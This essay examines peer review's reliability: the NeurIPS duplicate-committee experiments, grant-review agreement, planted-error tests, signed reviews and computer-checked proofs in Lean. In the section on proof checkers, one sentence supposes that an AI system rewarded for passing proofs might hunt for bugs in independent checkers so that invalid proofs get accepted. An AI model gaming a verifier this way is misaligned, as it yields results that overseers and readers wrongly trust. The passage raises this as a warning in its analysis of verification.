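The best-known audits took place at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious. Usually three or four reviewers score each paper, and a more senior area chair leads their discussion and recommends a decision.

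### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the NeurIPS conference received 1,678 papers. The programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of them at random and divided the reviewers into two committees, which judged those papers separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers went through both reviews and that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (25.9%).

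Before the results came out, Lawrence had predicted 20% and Cortes 25%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%. So the committees disagreed about as often as people expected. The same result caused a stir when it was described another way, as one committee rejecting 21 of the 43 papers the other had accepted.

By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. That year's chairs ran a larger version of the experiment, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They duplicated a random tenth of the papers and gave each copy its own area chair and reviewers, who did not know that another copy existed. The authors did know, and had to answer both sets of reviews. When the first reviews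 went out, 882 duplicated papers were still in the running:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepts** | 99 | 107 |
| **First committee does not accept** | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers (107 + 96), or 23.0%. If each had accepted papers at random at the same average rate (22.7%), they would have disagreed on 35.1%. But of the committees' 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected.

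Both percentages count the same 203 papers. The first divides them by all 882, most of which neither committee accepted, and the second divides them by the acceptances alone:

share of acceptances overturned = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

The choice of committee changed the outcome for 23% of submissions. When one committee accepted a paper, the chance that the other would not was about 51% (0.230 / 0.454), and this figure matters more to an employer who counts a candidate's NeurIPS papers. For a paper that one committee did not accept, the chance that the other would accept it was 14.9%.

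The results resemble those of 2014, so the experiments give no sign that growth made reviewing noisier. Authors' replies may have slightly distorted the second experiment. In 50 cases, authors replied only to the reviewers of the higher-scoring copy, which could have widened the gap between the copies.

Nobody seems to have run a third such experiment. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) treats the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements and tries to supplement them with a simulation. The simulation uses public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, where submissions grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025. Simulated pairs of committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the period.

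The simulation probably underestimates disagreement slightly. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted a 21.9% disagreement rate for NeurIPS 2021, but the actual rate was 26.6% after Huang excluded 118 withdrawn papers. One likely reason is that the ICLR reviewers had already discussed the papers, so some of their agreement came from the discussion. The simulation also assumed that area chairs apply a fixed rule. When Huang let their decisions vary, the prediction rose to 25.7%.

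### Why committees agree least about the best papers

Most papers accepted at NeurIPS appear as posters, and a few also get a talk or a short "spotlight" presentation. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for a talk or spotlight, and agreed on only three. Of the 48 papers chosen by only one committee, the other accepted 22 as posters and rejected 26.

Area chairs also noted which of their decisions could easily have gone the other way, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could work out what would have happened at a stricter or more lenient conference. The last column is a calculation explained below.

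| What counts as acceptance | Acceptance rate | Papers the committees split on | Acceptances the other committee overturns | Overturned if scores alone decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 89% | 74% |
| Acceptances, minus the doubtful ones | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63% | 55% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 51% | 49% |
| Acceptances, plus near misses | 34.4% | 29.4% | 43% | 40% |

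As the conference becomes more selective, the committees split on fewer papers because they accept so few, but the list of accepted papers becomes more arbitrary. A chair who looked only at the third column would wrongly conclude that selectivity makes reviewing more consistent.

The average scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.586. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the papers it scores highest. At the actual acceptance rate, a paper needs to score about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean to get in. If the first committee scores a paper two standard deviations above the mean, some of that high score comes from reviewers who happened to like it, so the second committee will on average score it only about 1.2 above. That is still above the acceptance threshold, and the paper has about a 70% chance of getting in again. A talk or spotlight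 requires a score about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which the paper has a 20% chance of reaching.

A higher bar also leaves a larger share of the chosen papers close to it. If scores follow a bell curve, 71% of the papers above the bar for talks are within half a standard deviation of it, compared with 53% of those above the ordinary bar. A small change in score is therefore enough to exclude many of the chosen papers.

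This simple model's estimate is close to the actual figure for ordinary acceptances (49% against 51%) but well below it for talks and spotlights (74% against 89%). The organisers chose talks and spotlights partly for their appeal to a broad audience, and committees may agree even less about that than about quality. With only three papers in common, chance could also explain much of the difference.

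Crowding near the acceptance threshold also explains many of the ordinary splits. If the decisions that area chairs marked as close calls count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, area chairs said the paper had been borderline and there was no real dispute. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee was right.

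Some of the remaining splits were about facts. These disagreements were informative, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

### What the scores capture

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014 to separate the sources of variation. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's generosity (level noise), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (pattern noise). The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. NeurIPS chairs have long adjusted scores for generosity, but this removes less than a tenth of the variation. Half of the remaining variation comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share.

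Even that may be too favourable. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel much of their personal opinion, so with these variances the average scores of two committees should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which would make their shared opinion look like the quality of the paper.

Reviewers are not unusual in disagreeing about papers. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together and disagreed about their relative merits about a third of the time. A single score has to combine rigour, clarity, originality and importance, and people weigh these differently. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring them separately and letting the programme committee agree on the weights, much as the trucking investigators did with their fines.

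Agreement between committees does not prove that they judge quality well. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers only by counting their references. The same caution applies to *APRES* (2026), in which committees of AI reviewers agreed with one another more often than human committees do.

Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the 2014 scores predicted how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but clear (0.22, standard error 0.04). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

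Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers could recognise poor papers but not pick out the best. The evidence tends to support this, but it has limits. Citations measure attention, and a sound paper on an unfashionable subject may get little. Accepted papers also cover a narrower range of scores than the whole pool, which weakens any correlation between scores and citations. The comparison also omits 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence did not find.

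### Grant proposals

One might expect reviewers of grant proposals to agree less than reviewers of finished papers, because they have to predict whether the research will succeed rather than read its results.

The first large test used proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States. Members of Congress had accused it of favouring an "old boy" network. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), as described in Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them and narrowly rejected the rest. About a dozen new reviewers scored each proposal. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field, but the new scores would have reversed the decision on 25% to 30% of the proposals.

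A second review reversed a quarter or more of the NSF decisions, whereas tossing a coin would have reversed half. The correlations are slightly higher than the one at NeurIPS, where a second review rejected 51% of the accepted papers. The results differ mainly because NeurIPS accepted a smaller share of submissions. Under the same bell-curve assumption, correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 imply that 27% to 30% of decisions will change when half the proposals are funded, which is almost exactly what Cole and colleagues found. If the NSF had been as selective as NeurIPS, with reviewers no better or worse, nearly half of its grants would have gone to different proposals after a second review.

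In a later test, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found much less agreement. They imitated the review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, by recruiting 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 real cancer proposals, with about three main reviewers for each. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals rather than between their reviewers, was zero, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was 0.14.

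However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 proposals, nine of them after a revision, so the reviewers never saw a bad one. If a teacher tests only the best pupils in a school, small differences in marking can easily outweigh the differences between the pupils, even though the same marking might separate pupils across the whole school quite well.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had far more data in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, with about 26 reviewers for each of 48 proposals. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, which is the expected correlation between the averages of two such groups. Again, the NIH had eventually funded every proposal.

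Review scores look more reliable in funders' ordinary records, which include weak applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. With about five reviews per application, the average scores had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Averaging the scores of five reviewers as noisy as those in the study by Forscher and colleagues would give a reliability of only about 0.3. The countries and procedures also differ, but the wider range of application quality is a plausible reason for much of the gap.

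Reviewers can agree closely and still be unreliable at telling proposals apart. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* reports very high agreement among reviewers of proposals for European research fellowships, and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If every proposal is good and each reviewer gives it an 8 or a 9 at random, their scores for it will never differ by more than a point, but the scores will be useless for choosing between proposals.

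### Is peer review a better filter than ranker?

Boudreau brings together 52 published field experiments on peer review and concludes that changes in procedure affect reviewers' behaviour much more than their judgments, which depend on who the reviewers are and what they know. Boudreau also finds that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work.

Fairly direct evidence supports the first conclusion. When the *Journal of Public Economics* shortened its deadline from six weeks to four, reviewers submitted their reports more than 12 days sooner, but their recommendations did not measurably change. In another trial, a medical journal offered $250 per review, and the share of invitations that produced a report rose from 42% to 50%, with no visible effect on quality. Training, written feedback and mentoring did not improve reviews in several trials.

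But one experiment in the collection shows that procedure can change judgments a great deal. At Harvard Medical School, Lane and colleagues had reviewers score research proposals, then showed them invented scores attributed to other reviewers. Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.75 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43. Reviewers moved away from the invented scores in only 2 of 761 cases. Boudreau's first conclusion therefore seems to hold for deadlines, payments and training, but not for rules about what reviewers learn about one another's opinions.

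Boudreau argues that the choice of reviewer matters, citing an earlier experiment by Boudreau and others in which small random differences in how close reviewers' expertise was to a proposal shifted its score by nearly a point. The Norwegian data suggest that the match between reviewer and application matters more than the reviewer alone. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently agreed or disagreed with their colleagues, so removing a few eccentric reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

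The conclusion about filtering is the most important of the three and the hardest to test, because nobody knows the true quality of the work. Agreement between the NeurIPS committees doesn't show any special skill at spotting bad papers. When one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it 85% of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other accepted it only 49% of the time. A low acceptance rate is enough to produce this gap. Committees that decided at random would agree on 77% of the rejections and 23% of the acceptances. The bell-curve model, which assumes that reviewers judge good and bad papers with the same error, gives 86% and 51%.

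*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Yet their scores differed more on the poorer applications, because those covered a much wider range of scores and two reviewers could be far apart while both were well below the funding cutoff.

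Boudreau also cites the NSF and NIH studies as evidence that reviewers reliably identify proposals well below the funding line. Neither sample can show this, because the unfunded NSF proposals had come close to the line and the NIH had eventually funded every proposal in Pier's study.

The citation data are better evidence because they allow the scores to be compared with something outside the review. Experiments with planted errors also help, since reviewers missed most of the errors but usually still advised against publication. But a high rejection rate doesn't show that review works unless sound manuscripts fare better. Boudreau counts it as a success that more than 94% of 308 biomedical journals rejected a paper that *Nature* had already published. Some editors may have recognised the paper, but a journal that rejected every submission would also have counted as a success.

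The filtering claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. A stronger test would replicate a random sample of both accepted and rejected studies.

### More reviewers, discussion or a lottery

The obvious remedy for noise is to average more judgments. If the scores of two single reviewers correlate at *p*, the reliability of an average of *n* reviewers is

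reliability = *np* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*p*)

How much this helps depends on how closely reviewers agree to begin with. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies that found an average correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers of the same journal manuscript. Forscher and colleagues' estimate for NIH proposals implies a correlation of only about 0.08.

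| Reviewers | Reliability for journal manuscripts | Reliability for the NIH proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Each additional reviewer reduces disagreement by less than the one before. In Huang's simulation of ICLR 2025, committees of two disagreed on 30.3% of papers, committees of three on 26.7% and committees of four on 24.2%. Editors already struggle to find reviewers, as Aczel and colleagues note, so doubling the number for every submission is unrealistic. Adding reviewers only for borderline submissions would require fewer reviewers, and another opinion is most likely to change the decision there.

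In another trial that Boudreau describes, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) tested whether discussion corrects individual reviewers' errors, as funders often hope. They randomly divided 30 reviewers, paired by expertise, into two panels that assessed the same 65 proposals for the Academy of Finland, a public research funder. In each panel, two reviewers first scored a proposal alone, and then the whole panel discussed it and agreed on a score. The two panels' agreed scores differed by two or more points on a six-point scale for 26% of the proposals. Averaging each panel's two initial scores instead reduced this to 14%. Both methods scored 0.23 on a standard measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 65 proposals the estimates are rough, but they give no reason to think that the meetings made the decisions more reliable.

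Discussion does make people agree with those in the room. In the NIH simulation, reviewers also met in panels, and *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the results. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individual reviewers began at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, while agreement between panels was −0.05. Members of any one panel would have had good reason to think the meeting had resolved the uncertainty, even though other panels had settled on different views.

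At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards. Discussion can still help if it reveals a fact, such as a flaw in a proof that only one reviewer noticed. Reviewers could share such facts without seeing each other's scores, to avoid the influence of other reviewers' scores that Lane and colleagues measured.

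A more radical remedy is to stop ranking proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart. Forscher and colleagues discuss awarding grants by lottery among all proposals that meet a threshold of methodological soundness. They cite simulations in which this speeds up discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have overlooked. These results depend on the simulations' assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than a trial that follows the funded projects.

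A lottery replaces the unintended randomness of choosing reviewers with a deliberate draw. This doesn't reduce noise, but it is cheaper and can't favour famous applicants or fashionable topics. It also discards any real information in the ranking, and the NeurIPS figures give an idea of how much that is. Under the bell-curve model, a paper a tenth of a standard deviation above the acceptance line has about a 38% chance of acceptance by a second committee, and a paper equally far below has about a 32% chance, so a draw between them would lose very little. For papers half a standard deviation above and below the line, the chances are 49% and 23%, so a draw across that wider band would discard a real difference. A lottery among all sound proposals would discard still more, and it would depend entirely on the reviewers' ability to recognise which proposals are sound.

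## Test manuscripts with planted errors, and proofs checked by computer

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary submission contains, so editors can't tell how many its reviewers missed. They can plant errors in a manuscript instead and count how many of those the reviewers miss.

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues published such an experiment in 1998. They took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The typical reviewer among the 221 who responded named two of the eight. Nobody named more than five, and 16% named none. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports made a detectable difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

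In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues reported a similar test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They wrote up a fictitious trial of propranolol, a heart drug, as a treatment for migraine, and put in ten major and 13 minor errors. The journal's regular reviewers returned 203 reviews, of which 199 made one of three recommendations:

| Recommendation | Reviews | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
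|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Reviewers who found more errors tended to be harsher, but even those who advised rejection missed six of the ten major errors. Two-thirds of all reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

### Rejecting a paper without finding what is wrong with it

Reviewers found only a third of the major errors in the migraine paper, but just 15 of them wanted to accept it. A reviewer needs only one good reason to reject a paper. If a reviewer has a 34% chance of noticing each of ten major errors, independently, the chance of missing all ten is 0.66¹⁰, or 1.6%. If the paper has only one major error, the reviewer misses it 66% of the time, and three independent reviewers all miss it 29% of the time. So the reviewers who stopped the migraine paper would often let through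 an otherwise careful study with one fatal flaw.

Reviewers are less consistent than this calculation assumes. If every *BMJ* reviewer had a 25% chance of noticing each of eight weaknesses, 10% would have found none, but 16% found none. Some reviewers probably read much less carefully than others.

A reviewer may also reject a paper on a general impression, because the writing is sloppy or the conclusions sound inflated. This works as long as bad research tends to look bad, but it lets through unsound papers that look professional and can block sound papers that are badly written.

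Errors that reviewers miss still matter when a bad paper is rejected, because authors use the reports to revise it for another journal. If an author corrected every error named by a typical reviewer who recommended revision, the paper would look better but still contain about seven of its ten major errors. A reviewer at the next journal would miss all seven about 5% of the time. After another such round, five errors would remain and a reviewer would miss all of them about 13% of the time, so each revision would improve the paper but also make it harder to stop.

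Neither experiment included a sound version of the paper, so some reviewers may have rejected the flawed one only because they reject most papers they read.

### Two tests of journals

Other experimenters have tested whole journals, with very different results. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a spoof paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors for publication. The paper claimed that a substance from lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells more at higher doses, but its graph showed about the same effect at every dose. By the time he wrote, 157 journals had accepted it and 98 had rejected it, an acceptance rate of 62%. Comments on only 36 of the submissions identified any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

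Kelly Cobey and colleagues (2020), in *Stress testing journals*, took the published *Nature* article mentioned earlier, under grant and conference reviewing, and submitted it to 602 biomedical journals. Of the 308 that replied within about a month, four accepted it (1.3%), 13 asked for revisions and 291 rejected it.

The choice of journals explains part of the gap. Bohannon took many of his journals from a list of suspected predatory publishers, which collect fees and do little or no reviewing. Journals on that list accepted the spoof in 82% of their decisions, compared with 45% for journals from a directory meant to exclude such publishers. He tested no subscription journals. Cobey's team divided its sample about equally among subscription, open-access and presumed predatory journals, but the presumed predatory ones sent only 46 of the 308 replies, including all four acceptances.

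The time limit also matters because a journal that sends a paper to reviewers often needs more than a month. Cobey's team therefore mostly counted quick decisions by editors, which are usually rejections. Nearly half the journals, including about three-quarters of the predatory ones, had not answered by the deadline, and some of these may have accepted the paper later.

The faults also differed in kind. An editor can identify a published article with a web search or plagiarism software, without understanding the science, whereas somebody had to look at the graph to see what was wrong with the spoof. Even so, only 133 of the 291 rejections in Cobey's experiment cited plagiarism or another ethical problem. The other 158 journals gave no sign that they knew the paper was a duplicate. Neither 62% nor 1.3% is the error rate of peer review in general. Bohannon showed that many journals claiming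 to review papers hardly did so, which is a different failure from the missed errors at the *BMJ*.

### The name on the paper

In a 1982 study, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors and institutions. Three journals noticed, and eight of the other nine rejected the article they had once accepted. Noise alone could account for most of these rejections, although many readers blamed prejudice against unknown authors. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions, and in the NeurIPS experiments a second committee often overturned an acceptance even when it judged an identical paper under identical rules.

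Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's name affects reviewers' recommendations. The economist Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. The team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it for a real journal. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so a famous name could not influence who agreed. The reviewers then received the same paper with one author's name or none. They recommended rejection in 23% of cases when it named only Smith, 48% when it named no author and 65% when it named only Inoua.

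This is bias, so adding reviewers does not remove it. If two reviewers judge independently at these rates, both will recommend rejection 5% of the time when they see Smith's name and 42% of the time when they see Inoua's.

Reviewers can arguably give weight to a laureate's name, since the laureate's record is some evidence that the work is good. But the editor can see the name too. If both the reviewers and the editor take it into account, the same evidence is counted twice, and the reviews are less useful as an independent check. The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast in reputation, so the effect is probably smaller for most pairs of authors.

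Trials of hiding the names have been disappointing. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* reports that one early trial found that it improved reviews, but two larger ones did not. In one of the larger trials, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans compared reviews of papers submitted to the *BMJ* and found no important difference in quality, recommendations or the time reviewers spent. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* reports that the quality of reviews rose when the *Finnish Medical Journal* began to hide names, but the study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them.

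These results are consistent with Huber's. A trial that averages over all authors can miss a bias that helps the famous and hurts the unknown, because the two effects partly cancel. Hiding names also doesn't always work. In one study covered by the multi-disciplinary review, 38% of reviewers could still identify at least some of the authors.

### Training, checklists and specialist reviewers

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2004) tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, and sent them papers with nine planted major errors. Shortly afterwards, trained reviewers found about three of the nine and untrained reviewers about two. Six months later the advantage had disappeared. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, which 84% and 92% of the two trained groups did, compared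 with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation for a paper with nine major errors, but the trial could not show whether trained reviewers would also reject more sound papers.

Mentoring and written feedback did not improve reviews either. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) describes a four-year trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which experienced reviewers guided new ones through their first three reviews. *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* reports two earlier trials in which the same journal sent written feedback to reviewers with mediocre ratings.

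The most encouraging evidence is for adding a statistical reviewer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials at biomedical journals, found that this improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, while a checklist made no clear difference. Each estimate rests on only two trials, and raters judged how well the articles reported their methods and results, not whether the findings were true. In one trial, Erik Cobo and colleagues (2007) at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* tested both interventions on the same pool of manuscripts. Statisticians' comments improved the articles, but suggesting a checklist to the ordinary reviewers did not clearly help.

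A statistician is likely to catch errors that clinicians miss. If a clinician has a 25% chance of spotting a statistical flaw, adding a second clinician raises the chance that somebody will spot it to 44% at best, while adding a statistician with a 70% chance raises it to 78%. *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review* reports that from 1997 *Annals of Emergency Medicine* also sent every original research article to one of two methodology and statistics reviewers.

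### Signed and published reviews

Reviewers named to authors wrote reports of about the same quality as anonymous reviewers in a 1999 *BMJ* trial, although public accountability might be expected to make them take more care. The trial covered 125 manuscripts, each with two reviewers, and told the authors the name of only one. Of the reviewers asked to be named, 35% declined to review, compared with 23% of those allowed to stay anonymous. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* cites a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in which signed reports scored 5.5% higher. It also found a similar difference in favour of signed reviews between two biology and medicine journals, only one of which used them, but this is weak support because the journals can differ in many other ways.

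The meta-analysis found that signed reports were very slightly better (0.14 standard deviations) and that signing lowered the odds of a recommendation to reject by 44%. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half the papers, reviewers who signed would recommend rejecting about 36%. Reviewers may be reluctant to offend a colleague who might one day judge their own work. Fewer rejections would let through more sound papers but also more unsound ones, and no trial has measured the balance.

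The *BMJ* adopted signed reviews in 1999 even though its trial had found no improvement in quality. The editors thought it fairer for authors to know who had judged them, and the trial had not shown that signing reviews did harm. In a later trial with 558 manuscripts, the *BMJ* told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website. The quality of the reviews did not change, but those reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on each report.

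Since 2020, *Nature* has let authors choose to have reviewers' reports published with their papers. In June 2025 it made publication of the reports automatic for newly submitted research papers that it accepts. Reviewers may still stay anonymous, which avoids the main drawback of signing. There is some evidence that publishing reports does little harm. Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues (2019) examined 18,525 reviews from five journals that began publishing reports and found no significant drop in reviewers' willingness to take part. Only about 8% of the reviewers agreed to publish their names.

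When a journal publishes its reviewers' reports, readers can see whether anyone questioned the statistics, and researchers can study what reviewers miss without planting errors. The reviews themselves will not necessarily be better. *Nature* does not publish the reports on papers it rejects, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate how often it rejects sound work.

### A proof that the referees could not certify

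In most subjects, reviewers cannot fully establish that a paper is correct. Mathematics is an exception in principle, because every step of a proof either follows from earlier steps or does not, but referees get tired and can miss errors.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than about 74% of space, the density of the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 referees, who reported after more than four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal still published the proof in 2005.

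Small doubts add up in a long proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a referee is 99.99% sure that each one is correct, the referee should be only about 90% sure of the whole proof, assuming errors in different steps are independent.

Hales had meanwhile started a project to have computers check every step. He and a large team finished it in August 2014, using the proof checkers HOL Light and Isabelle. The user of a proof checker writes the definitions, the theorem and the whole argument in a formal language. A small core program, called the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A proof written this way is usually much longer than the version for human readers. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. It also traces the history of Lean, the checker that most mathematicians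 now use, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct.

AI has removed much of the labour. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis together with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for the problem needs exponential time, meaning that the number of steps grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. That exponent divided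 by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*.

The refutation of the hypothesis was announced with a completed computer check, which Hales's proof did not have until sixteen years after its announcement. Within two days, the Computational Complexity blogger was treating the hypothesis as dead without having checked the proof personally. Mathematicians still wanted a proof they could follow, which a Lean file does not provide. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly posted versions aimed at simplicity instead of speed, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

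### What the checker guarantees

If the kernel works correctly and the proof uses only accepted axioms, the formal statement follows from those axioms. The proof's length and the writer's reputation make no difference. A correct kernel catches every invalid step, whereas the *BMJ* reviewers caught two of eight planted errors.

But kernels are programs and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to prove the statement "False", from which any theorem follows. The developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

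A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Lean (2026) warns that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, and Kumar demonstrated this. Two programs with unrelated bugs are unlikely to accept the same invalid proof by accident. They protect much less against someone searching for bugs in both, as an AI system might if it is rewarded for any proof that passes.

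### Is it the right theorem?

Bugs in proof checkers are rare, and mistakes in the statement being proved are more common. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof, so anyone trying to prove it would discover the mistake.

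A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof passes the check. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the conditions, so Lean would accept a one-line proof.

People can usually spot such mistakes in two lines, but many modern theorems depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Some of these define the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general family, and the Xena post reported in November 2026 that its author had yet to meet anyone who had carefully checked them. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system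 proved it. That is reasonable evidence against some errors, because if a definition had described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. However, if a definition let in too much, the theorem could still be true, though weaker than mathematicians wanted.

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 cases counted in the Xena post, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title might easily assume so. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

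The physicists and mathematicians who examined OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory faced the same problem with more at stake. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Early in November, a committee of five, Douglas and colleagues, was comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones. Later that month, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Experts had to notice this weakness, but a computer could run the stronger tests the committee then wrote, and the submission passed them.

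### Importance and credit

Checking a proof by computer also does not establish whether the theorem matters. The Exponential Time Hypothesis mattered because researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. That does not make the new algorithm useful. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, its exponent at a million variables is still about 0.97*n*, compared with *n* for trying every possibility. The exponent does not fall to half of *n* until there are 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. Someone choosing software and someone studying the limits of computation could reasonably disagree about whether the theorem matters.

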